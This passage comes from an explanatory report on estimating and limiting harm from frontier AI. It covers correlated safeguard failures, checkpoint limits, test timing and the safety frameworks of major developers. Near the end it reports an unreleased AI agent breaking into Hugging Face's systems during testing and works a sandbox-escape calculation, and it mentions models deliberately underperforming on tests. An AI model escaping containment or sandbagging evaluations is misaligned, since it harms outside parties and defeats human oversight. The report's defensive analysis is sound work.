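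The table covers cases between these extremes and shows how much a third safeguard of the same quality would help. In every row, each safeguard alone misses 10% of attempts.

| Attempts that defeat every safeguard for the same reason | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

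A small shared weakness quickly makes additional safeguards less useful. With no shared weakness, the third safeguard cuts failures to a tenth. With a shared weakness in only 1% of attempts, it cuts them by less than half. Testers who examine each safeguard separately would measure 10% every time and couldn't tell which row applied, so they have to test the safeguards together. This is often impossible at an early stage, when one of them may not exist. (The overlap can also be smaller than chance would produce, if the developer designs one safeguard to catch what the other misses.)

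A Bayesian network can represent a shared weakness that analysts have identified. If they suspect a connection but can't name its cause, Touzet and colleagues suggest a copula, a function that links separate probability distributions without changing any of them. Analysts can keep the 10% for each safeguard and vary the strength of the connection. The result depends on the copula they choose, and there may be no data to guide that choice.

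Failures can also coincide across users. Wisakanto and colleagues describe how biased diagnoses could spread through healthcare if many providers adopt similar models. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a dangerous fault in their AI system. If each hospital's system is different, about ten will have a fault. If they all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that no hospital has the fault and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases, but patients can go to another hospital if only ten are affected.

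### How errors multiply

Analysts might estimate fraud losses by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success, the harm per success and the share of attempts that safeguards miss. If they are 90% sure that each true value lies between about a third of their best guess and three times that guess, a tenfold range, then the range for the product is wider than tenfold.

| Uncertain inputs | Width of the range if errors are unrelated | Width if every error is in the same direction |
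|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 26 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 54 times | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The middle column assumes that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve. Some errors then cancel others, so the exponent grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, from 1 for one input (10¹) to 2 for four inputs (10²). The last column assumes that the analyst is either too optimistic about every input or too pessimistic about every input.

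If the best guess for added harm is $80 million, four unrelated errors give a range of $8 million to $800 million. The allowance of $40 million lies inside that range, so we can't tell from the estimate whether the assistant is acceptable. If the best guess were $10 billion, we could tell that the assistant is unacceptable, because even a tenfold error would leave the harm far above the allowance.

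Uncertainty also raises the average harm. The middle estimate is $80 million, but the average over all the possibilities is about $210 million. A developer who compares the middle estimate with a tolerance for expected harm therefore ignores more than half of the expected harm.

### Rare outcomes that dominate the average

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose criminals commit 100 frauds a year that cost $1 million each, and larger frauds are less frequent. The table shows how much each size of fraud adds to the average yearly loss, in millions of dollars, if frequency falls twentyfold, tenfold or fivefold with each tenfold increase in size.

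| Size of one loss | Frequency falls 20 times | Frequency falls 10 times | Frequency falls 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $10 million | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| $100 million | 25 | 100 | 400 |
| $1 billion | 12.5 | 100 | 800 |
| $10 billion | 6.25 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Average a year | 194 | 500 | 3,100 |

In the last column, more than half of the average comes from a loss that happens about once in six years. An analyst with three years of records would probably not see one, and would then estimate the average at half its true value or less. The average also depends on the largest loss the table includes. If a $100 billion loss were possible, the average in the last column would double again.

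Financial firms address this problem with "conditional value at risk", such as the average loss on the worst 5% of days. Without it, a bank may report that it will lose no more than $1 million on 95% of days, but not whether a bad day costs $2 million or $2 billion. A body that sets a tolerance for AI could ask for the same measure, but analysts would have to estimate it from the outcomes they know least about. Touzet and colleagues warn that analysts short of time may underestimate catastrophic outcomes. They add that analysts using a popular method for pricing cyber risk often assume independent causes and limited losses to keep the calculation manageable, and that these assumptions can hide shared failures and heavy tails.

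### The objection to hardware methods

Some critics doubt that there is a stable probability to estimate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers have borrowed hardware safety methods, including fault trees, that don't suit AI. Hardware parts fail at random, for instance when radiation damages a component, and engineers know the average time between failures. Software fails systematically, meaning that a flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise, until somebody changes the design.

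On this view, a filter's 10% failure rate describes how often the test happened to trigger the flaw. It isn't a property of the filter in the way a pump's failure rate is a property of the pump, because a criminal who finds the flaw can trigger it every time. Measuring the rate more precisely wouldn't help, and might distract engineers from finding the flaw. Methods that examine a system part by part also miss failures caused by interactions between the parts.

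Khlaaf's second objection is that general-purpose models have no defined conditions of use. An engineer can assess a self-driving car for certain roads, speeds and weather, which together form its "operational design domain". Without such limits, general-purpose models have so many possible applications that Khlaaf says their risk has become intractable to evaluate. She recommends defining a domain for AI systems too, and building on methods that examine whole systems, such as the US military's system safety standard.

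Defenders of numerical estimates can answer the first objection by treating experts' probabilities as degrees of belief, as Touzet and colleagues recommend. Analysts then revise these probabilities as evidence arrives. Even if the filter doesn't fail at random, analysts can be unsure whether it has a flaw that criminals will find, and a probability of 0.3 is how strongly they believe that it does. But this number isn't based on thousands of hours of testing, as a pump's failure rate is, so it should carry less weight.

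The second objection is harder to answer for an early evaluation. A developer can estimate the harm from an office assistant that drafts emails and state that the estimate applies only to that use. If the company later lets the assistant make payments, neither the estimate nor any checkpoint limit based on it still applies.

### The objection to undeclared assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue more broadly, in *Declare and Justify*, that developers can't infer safety from test results without assumptions they rarely state and often can't defend. They identify seven assumptions behind using today's tests to predict dangerous abilities in future models. One is that testers can rely on precursors, the simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones.

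| Assumption | Can developers justify it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant threat | Perhaps eventually for human misuse; not for systems acting on their own |
| The test tasks measure the precursors | Possibly for misuse; unclear for systems acting on their own |
| Dangerous abilities can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers bring out the model's full ability | Possibly for misuse; unclear for systems acting on their own |
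| Enough training separates the precursors from the danger | No |
| Evaluators track everything that improves models | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts of future abilities are accurate | No track record exists |

These judgements date from November 2024, and most of them distinguish misuse from systems acting on their own. Testers can hope to match the skill of a human criminal, but a model acting on its own might find methods no human would think of.

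The objection is strongest when all the assumptions have to hold at once. If the seven assumptions were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 70%. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They say development of high-risk systems should stop unless the experts judge the assumptions very likely to hold.

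Wisakanto and colleagues accept the demand for openness. Their assessors record the assumptions, the evidence, possible biases, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. But they don't require a developer to stop whenever an assumption is weak.

Analysts can also include doubt about an assumption in the calculation by giving it a probability. Suppose the assistant scores 0.25 on the phone test, which corresponds to $30 million of added harm from supplier fraud, within the $40 million allowance. The testers think there is a 20% chance that they have missed much of its ability and that its real score is 0.8, which corresponds to $96 million. Expected added harm is 0.8 × $30 million plus 0.2 × $96 million, or about $43 million, so the assistant fails. The 20% is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming 0%, which is much harder to defend.

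This approach works less well for an assumption such as "evaluators have considered every relevant threat", because nobody can say how much harm an unknown threat would cause. If the worst case is very bad, Barnett and Thiergart's demand to stop is most persuasive for this kind of assumption.

### The objection that numbers give guesses false authority

The estimated probability of harm depends on which harms people choose to count, over what period and for whom, even though it may look objective. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) argues that these choices are political. For example, $40 million of fraud could mean 20 large companies losing $2 million each or 40,000 pensioners losing $1,000 each, and many people would accept the first more readily. The paper also recommends that assessors consider how harm builds up over time, and whether the people exposed to it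 agreed to the risk or have any control over it.

Some critics think numbers are most misleading when nobody can yet list the kinds of harm involved. If an AI system gradually made public institutions dependent on one company, an analyst who could measure only fraud might report a precise figure for the less important harm. Calling a danger a "risk" can also favour developers, because the danger may stay in place during lengthy studies and people who object to it may have to prove that it is unacceptable.

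Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a similar failure, in which a document merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that written arguments for AI safety could do the same if developers wait until just before release to prepare them. They say that aircraft systems are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, not because aircraft don't crash in tests.

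The main reply is that a threshold set without probabilities contains the same guesses. A company that allows a test score of 0.4 but not 0.5 has judged the harm at 0.4 acceptable, whether or not it has written down a probability. If it has, a critic can ask where the figure came from, replace it and see whether the decision changes. Troxell and colleagues don't oppose probabilities, and they also want hidden judgements made explicit. Their remaining disagreement with those who calculate expected harm is about how the number is used afterwards, since a busy official may remember it and forget the list of harms it left out. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give numbers too much weight. One remedy is to treat a serious harm that nobody can measure as a separate reason to stop, so that a low estimate of total harm can't override it.

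### How well experts estimate

An expert is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Trainers can check this with questions that have known answers. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the true value. An expert who gets only ten right is overconfident and should give wider ranges. Touzet and colleagues recommend such training, along with panels of varied experts so that individual biases partly cancel. One common bias is to overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, such as a recent accident in the news.

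It is far harder to check whether experts are calibrated about severe harm from AI. If an expert made 100 forecasts of 1% and was perfectly calibrated, only one of the events would happen on average, and three or more would happen by luck about 8% of the time. Checking forecasts of 1 in 10,000 would take far more forecasts than anyone has made. An expert who does well on questions about next month's ransomware attacks has shown some skill, but that skill may not carry over to a kind of attack that has never happened.

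In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, the nine specialists disagreed most about quantities for the most capable AI systems, and a specialist's stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether the others would agree. Even close agreement would have been only weak evidence that their estimates were accurate, because specialists who read the same reports can make the same mistake.

When experts disagree widely, the method of combining their answers can determine the result. For example, one expert might put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a million.

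| Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Take the higher estimate | 1 in 100 |
| Average the probabilities | About 1 in 200 |
| Average the logarithms | 1 in 10,000 |

If the tolerance is 1 in 1,000, the system fails under the first two methods and passes under the third. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to examine each other's reasons and then choose the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid underestimating the risk, but this gives a lot of influence to whoever decides what counts as reasonable. Analysts could also report each expert's estimate separately, so that the deciding body can see that it is choosing between two views of the world rather than two nearly equal figures.

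### Wide bands and later corrections

Wisakanto and colleagues' bands include six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Each level has reference points, such as numbers of deaths or amounts of economic damage, so that two assessors who choose the same level mean roughly the same thing. An assessor may be able to defend a probability range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" even if they can't defend a precise figure such as 0.4%.

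Bands show the uncertainty but don't reduce it. If an event has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, its expected harm is between $1 million and $100 million. If the tolerance is $40 million, it falls inside that range, so the deciding body needs a rule, such as comparing the top of the range with the tolerance. Bands can also hide large changes in the chance. It could rise from 1 in 900 to 1 in 110 without leaving its band, while a much smaller rise from 1 in 101 to 1 in 99 would move it to the next band.

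Later evidence can narrow the bands. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers keep re-evaluating a system after release until they retire it. Less serious events usually come before the final harm, and analysts can use them to update their estimates. In the hospital example, 100 requests a year lead to an average of nine contained intrusions and one shutdown. If hospitals report 30 contained intrusions in a year, analysts have good reason to raise their estimate of shutdowns before one happens, and to lower the limits for models still in training.

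Correction works best for frequent, limited harms. It works badly if the first serious event is a catastrophe, or if nobody can tell whether attackers used AI.

### Three ways to decide without good estimates

A developer can still estimate the harm without experience of the system. Touzet and colleagues argue that rough figures help people compare scenarios, find the steps where AI adds most to the harm, and decide what to measure next. Estimates of how two systems compare can be much more reliable than estimates of the total harm from either. If two versions of the assistant would attract the same unknown number of criminals, that number cancels out when the developer compares their expected harm. An estimate can also be enough to decide whether the harm is tolerable if it is far above or below the tolerance. Estimates are least useful when they are close to the tolerance, or when most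 of the harm may come from pathways nobody has listed.

Using capability thresholds as the main rule avoids having to estimate harm again for every decision. Testers can agree on whether a model has completed a set of tasks even if they disagree about what criminals will do with it. But choosing the threshold still requires a judgement about harm. Touzet and colleagues stress that an ability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. If the number of skilled criminals doubled, the same score would mean more harm, but the threshold would stay the same until someone revised it.

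For the worst outcomes, Touzet and colleagues want guarantees that don't depend on a probability. They examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. A reactor's designers, for example, must show that its emergency cooling would protect the core after a major pipe break, even if the worst single safety-system failure happened at the same time. An aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme requires evidence for certification to come from observations, measurements or tests, such as proof that a hull withstands a certain pressure. It doesn't accept probabilities as evidence because nobody can verify them.

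Meeting these requirements shows that a system survives the accidents on a list, but here too a disaster could still happen through a pathway that isn't listed. The Three Mile Island accident involved a sequence of equipment failures and human errors that had been hard to predict with this kind of analysis, and it led nuclear regulators to rely more on probabilities.

Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI risks are so severe that their probability must be zero, but accept that developers can't currently guarantee this. General-purpose models can behave in too many ways for anyone to list every possible accident, and they may find ways around a safety rule. Engineers also can't safely stage a real loss of control as a test. The researchers therefore call for work on provably safe AI systems.

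Narrower guarantees are already possible. If the office assistant has no access to the payment system and the access controls work, it can't order a payment itself, however capable it is. A developer can decide this before training, without a forecast or an expert panel. But access controls wouldn't stop the assistant from persuading an employee to order the payment.

| Response | Most useful when | Main weakness |
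|---|---|---|
| Estimate the harm anyway | The harm resembles something that already happens, or is far from the tolerance | Errors multiply, and unlisted pathways are missing |
| Rely on capability thresholds | Testers can measure the ability well but not its effects | The judgement about harm is hidden in the choice of level |
| Require guarantees | The worst outcome is unacceptable at any realistic probability | Few guarantees exist for general-purpose models |

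A developer can use different responses for different pathways, such as an estimate for supplier fraud and a capability threshold for help with biological weapons. The hardest case is a planned model that might cause a catastrophe and for which no guarantee exists. Touzet and colleagues suspect that guarantees will become necessary at about the level of ability where tests stop being reliable, because models reach the top of the available tests or deliberately underperform on them. A developer who expects a model to reach that level can't count on either tests or guarantees being ready in time, and has to consider this when deciding whether to begin training.

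## Safety margins, the timing of tests, and current practice

The backward analysis of the office assistant gave a checkpoint limit of 0.23, which is the finished assistant's limit of 1/3 minus the 0.10 that later training and tools are expected to add. This leaves no safety margin. If the true gain is as likely to be above 0.10 as below it, a checkpoint that scores 0.23 has an even chance of becoming an assistant that exceeds its limit. How far the developer should lower the checkpoint limit depends on how uncertain the gain is and on whether wrongly passing a checkpoint would be worse than wrongly failing one.

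### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

In a false alarm, the developer stops training or adds safeguards even though the finished assistant would have stayed within its limit. In a miss, the developer carries on and the assistant exceeds the limit. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a miss, and p the probability that the finished assistant will exceed its limit.

Acting is a mistake only if the assistant would have been acceptable, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F. Carrying on is a mistake only if the assistant exceeds its limit, so the expected cost of carrying on is p × M. The developer should therefore act when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

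p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability passes 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

A miss at a checkpoint can cost less than a dangerous release, because a later test may still catch the problem. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 million in delays and a dangerous release would cost $180 million. If later tests have a 50% chance of preventing that release, a miss at the checkpoint costs $90 million on average, ignoring the money wasted on further training. The ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is then nine. This lower cost depends on the later tests taking place and not having the same blind spots as the first one.

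The two costs also fall on different people. The company pays for a delay, while most of the fraud victims have no connection to the company. If the company counted only a third of M, it would wait until the probability reached 25%. A regulator could prevent this by setting the ratio itself.

The rule simplifies by treating every miss as equally bad. A finished score of 0.34 would add about $41 million of fraud a year, barely more than the $40 million allowed, while a perfect score would add $120 million. Where harm varies this much, M should be the average cost of the possible misses. For a possible catastrophe, M might be a million times F, and the developer should then act at a probability of one in a million. No checkpoint test could show that the probability is lower than that, so the developer would have to act whatever the score.

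### The last step of the fraud example

Suppose earlier projects suggest that the gain after the checkpoint follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.06. One-tenth of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so there is a 10% chance that the gain will exceed 0.10 + 1.28 × 0.06, or about 0.177. Subtracting this from 1/3 gives a checkpoint limit of about 0.16. The safety margin is the difference between 0.23 and 0.16.

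The table shows the expected cost of each choice at several checkpoint scores, with F at $10 million and M at $90 million.

| Checkpoint score | Chance that the finished assistant exceeds 1/3 | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | $9.9 million | $1.2 million |
| 0.15 | 8% | $9.2 million | $7.4 million |
| 0.20 | 29% | $7.1 million | $26 million |
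| 0.25 | 61% | $3.9 million | $55 million |

The developer also has to allow for the time between tests. Suppose the score may rise by another 0.04 before the next test. A model that scores 0.15 today would pass, but it could reach 0.19 before anyone tests it again. To keep it from passing 0.16 unnoticed, the developer has to act at about 0.12. (It should subtract the 0.04 only if the predicted gain of 0.10 doesn't already include it.)

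Better predictions would allow a higher limit. Before the allowance for time between tests, halving the standard deviation of the prediction error to 0.03 would raise the limit from 0.16 to about 0.19, and doubling it to 0.12 would lower the limit to 0.08. Uncertainty in the checkpoint score also lowers the limit. With only 100 test calls, a score near 0.15 has a standard deviation of about 0.036 from chance alone, which reduces the limit to about 0.14.

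The bell curve is an assumption, and it is wrong if abilities appear suddenly, as they did in some of the prediction studies. With the earlier three-in-ten chance of a sudden jump to 0.8, even a checkpoint that scores zero would fail at the 10% line.

### What a low limit costs

A low limit stops many harmless projects. For example, 300 projects might have checkpoint scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.30 and later gains that follow the same bell curve.

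| Checkpoint limit | Projects stopped | Stopped unnecessarily | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 70 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.16 | 140 | 73 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 180 | 110 | 1 |

Lowering the limit from 0.23 to 0.16 causes 51 more false alarms and prevents 19 misses, which is worthwhile if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it again to 0.12 causes another 37 false alarms and prevents only two or three more misses, unless scores rise between tests. Testing more often would reduce the need for this extra margin, so if a test is much less of a burden than a false alarm, the developer should do that and keep the limit near 0.16.

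A cheaper response to a high score also reduces the cost of false alarms. If the developer first runs a more thorough test that costs $1 million, a false alarm costs only that much. With M still at $90 million, the rule is then to act at a probability of about 1%, which corresponds to a checkpoint score of about 0.10. The developer could have two thresholds, one at 0.10 for further testing and one at 0.16 for stopping or adding safeguards. This works only if the second test can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

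### Test intervals and delays

The 0.04 allowance for the time between tests covers only part of the delay. Suppose the assistant's score rises by 0.01 a week and the developer tests it every four weeks. If analysing the results takes a week, and agreeing on safeguards and installing them takes two more, the score can rise by a further 0.03 while training continues. The general rule is

limit = 0.156 − weekly rise × (weeks between tests + weeks to respond)

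which here gives about 0.09. Testing every week instead would raise the limit to about 0.12, but no schedule can remove the three weeks of response time. The developer could pause training until it had responded, at the cost of leaving expensive computers idle.

Training doesn't progress at a steady rate per week, so some policies measure the interval between tests in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. For example, three times the computation with a method three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. This measure can miss improvements developers make after the initial training, so a policy may also need to limit the time between tests.

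Testing more often can make each test less thorough. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, because its teams wanted to improve how they drew out the model's abilities. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led teams to put frequency before thoroughness. A longer interval gives testers more time but requires a larger safety margin, so the company could not simply keep its old limits.

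Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how tests can fall behind. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, y, and give the tests a sensitivity, r(y), which describes how readily they detect danger at each level. Testers take the highest level they detect as their estimate of how dangerous the AI system is. The model assumes that a test never finds a danger the system doesn't pose, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. If the system has reached level y, and the threshold is y*, the probability that testers notice it has crossed the threshold is

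1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

In an invented example, the threshold is 50 on a scale of 100 and the sensitivity is 0.1 per point. The last column shows the effect of having no tests for levels between 50 and 60.

| True level of danger | Chance of detection with tests at every level | Chance of detection with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 55 | 39% | 0% |
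| 60 | 63% | 0% |
| 70 | 86% | 63% |
| 80 | 95% | 86% |

The ten-point gap delays detection until a system has gained another ten points, which takes two months if AI systems gain five points a month. Even without the gap, a system that has only just crossed the threshold will almost certainly go unnoticed. An alert level below the threshold helps. With an alert at 40, testers have a 63% chance of raising the alarm by the time the system reaches 50, and with an alert at 30 they have an 86% chance.

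Bova and his coauthors advise developers to divide their effort between tests near the level that leading systems seem to have reached and tests for much more severe dangers. The first kind tracks steady progress, and the second limits how far a system could get before anyone noticed. They also warn that competition between companies can prevent the tests from being built up or stop companies from acting on the results. Their model is better for comparing test programmes than for setting a limit, because the sensitivity of real tests is hard to measure and dangers may not fit on one scale.

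### What the companies' policies require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to the two lines in the fraud example. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also defines "alert thresholds", which serve the same purpose as the 0.04 allowance: they should warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, specialists assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response.

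If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may change the alert threshold. This makes sense if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets the company move the threshold after seeing the score. The framework gives no scores for the alerts. It requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, the company checks after each round of further training whether abilities have risen enough to need another assessment. It may also test more often if fast progress is using up its safety buffer.

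Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing specific safeguards. It says it can't always predict which ones will suit future models. The buffer then has to cover the time needed to choose, build and test them.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between its current models and the danger point. If a model just met that rule and the company tested again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, compute could still grow another 1.5-fold before the danger point while the company responded. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer. It had also found that its tests in one area were not suited to establishing the buffer. The usual response to poor predictions is a wide margin, whereas removing the number made the policy reflect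 the state of the science more accurately but left outsiders less able to check it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) describes its thresholds in words and says that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. These deadlines apply only to publication. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, although the company says it may pause in others. For automated research, the policy suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might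 be sensible.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI wanted tests it could run more often because it could now improve models without a major new training run.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyber abilities, and began to monitor all uses of Astra that involved tools. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's report explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage. The cost rule calls for acting before confirmation when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, although OpenAI did not publish a probability or a ratio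 of costs.

In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a governance framework with its own account of how its practices align with California's law and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. Outsiders can't learn from such a general statement which checkpoint score would lead the company to act.

### Rules for less advanced developers

A developer whose models are well behind the leading ones can use cheaper tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, offers a template for such companies called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The developer fills in maximum scores for general abilities, such as mathematics and programming, and for dangerous subjects. It sets the maximum scores for dangerous subjects, called "pre-hazard thresholds", well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from 2024. For example, on one test of biology laboratory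 protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. A cautious developer might set its threshold for that test at 10%.

If a model reaches any of these scores, or has special training on chemical or biological data, stricter rules apply. The developer must run thorough evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before it scales up a leading model, it must write a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the next round of training won't cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and have an outside reviewer approve it. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it must halt frontier development until it can.

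The template also asks the developer to publish two scores for each dangerous ability. One is the developer's best estimate of the score at which a model would have the ability, and the other is a lower score below which the developer is confident that a model doesn't have it. In the fraud example, the first would be 0.33 for the finished assistant. Outsiders could then see the safety margin, which a policy that gives only one score or none doesn't show.

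The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a similar progression from cheap tests to expensive ones among leading developers. Developers can first compare a new model with an older one they judged safe. If the new model isn't clearly weaker, they can test whether it removes a bottleneck, such as a beginner's lack of laboratory skills. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of an attack and measure how much the model helps.

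During training, developers can also measure how well a model predicts scientific or technical text, which gives an indication of its abilities before ordinary tests become useful. The Forum warns that a model may gain a new kind of ability, such as using a computer, without scoring higher on general tests. Comparing its scores with an older model's would miss this, so specialists have to consider whether the new ability creates a pathway to harm.

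### Which lines come from an estimate of harm

None of the rules below calculates a test limit from a numerical estimate of harm. They differ in how closely they connect ability with harm.

| Rule | Early test or trigger | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's critical levels | Alert thresholds, without published scores; checks after further training | Pathways to severe harm, analysed in words |
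| Anthropic's thresholds | Reports every 3–6 months; analysis within 30 days for some internal models | Judgement about which abilities would be dangerous |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level | Safeguards during development | A description of what the model can do |
| METR's pre-hazard thresholds | Maximum scores on cheap tests | Comparison with human experts and 2024 models |
| Frontier Model Forum's cyber thresholds | Assessments against agreed abilities | Discussion among experts at member companies |

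Google DeepMind works backward from severe harm. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to such harm, then defines each critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. But the definitions do not quantify the harm or its probability, and the company says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online commentary, welcomes several of the 2026 changes but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

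METR's comparison with older models has some connection to observed harm. If millions of people have used a model without a catastrophe, a weaker model with similar tools and safeguards is unlikely to cause one. This argument doesn't require estimating the number of criminals or their success rate. But it no longer applies once a developer's model is stronger than every model with a long record of use, which is when the developer most needs a limit.

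The Frontier Model Forum calls clear thresholds for cyber attacks "inherently difficult" to establish, because people keep finding new flaws and fixing old ones. Agreement among specialists at its member companies is useful evidence about what a model could do, but weaker evidence about how much harm the public should tolerate, since false alarms hurt those companies.

### Harm that begins during development

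In July 2026, an AI agent from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the model was unreleased and that OpenAI was testing its cyber abilities internally at the time. An estimate that counts harm only after customers get access would have put this harm at zero, and the cyber calculation by Anterola and colleagues would have put it close to zero.

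Company policies have a similar gap. As of July, OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical, so its rule requiring extra safeguards during development had not taken effect. Google DeepMind requires safeguards to reduce misuse risk to an acceptable level before external release, but not before internal use or further development. Its separate process for models that might undermine human control does cover high-risk internal use.

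Analysts can account for risks during development by adding a pathway that starts with a test. In an invented example, a developer runs 2,000 tests of an agent with strong hacking skills. In one test in 1,000, the agent tries to reach outside systems. The sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent, fails in 5% of those cases, and staff fail to stop half of the escapes in time. The expected number of intrusions is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.05. If the developer will accept only 0.01, backward analysis gives a maximum sandbox failure rate of 1%. The developer can test the sandbox against that limit before testing the agent.

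Expected harm grows with the number of tests here, as it does with the number of users after release. If the developer ran 100,000 tests with the original sandbox, it should expect 2.5 intrusions. The figures also assume that the sandbox fails independently in each test. If the agent finds a flaw that works every time, later tests are much more dangerous than the developer would expect from the 5% figure.

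Some tests are themselves dangerous, because testers often need to remove a model's safeguards and give it powerful tools to find out what it can do. A developer can start with simpler tasks and no internet connection, and require a stronger sandbox before moving to harder tasks. The threshold then determines whether the next test may begin, as well as whether training may continue.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company made after the incident. It paused the use of its leading models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold while it did smaller ones. New barriers should stop an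 intruder who gets past one control from reaching the internet. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run that used tools.

For an agent that is already acting, a test every few weeks is far too slow. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. Pausing by default makes sense because a short pause does much less harm than an intrusion. But up to an hour may pass before the agent is stopped, and a fast agent could do a great deal of damage by then, so the sandbox has to contain it without help from the staff.

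OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Unlike a false alarm, this overhead is constant. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, and introducing safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranges safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.
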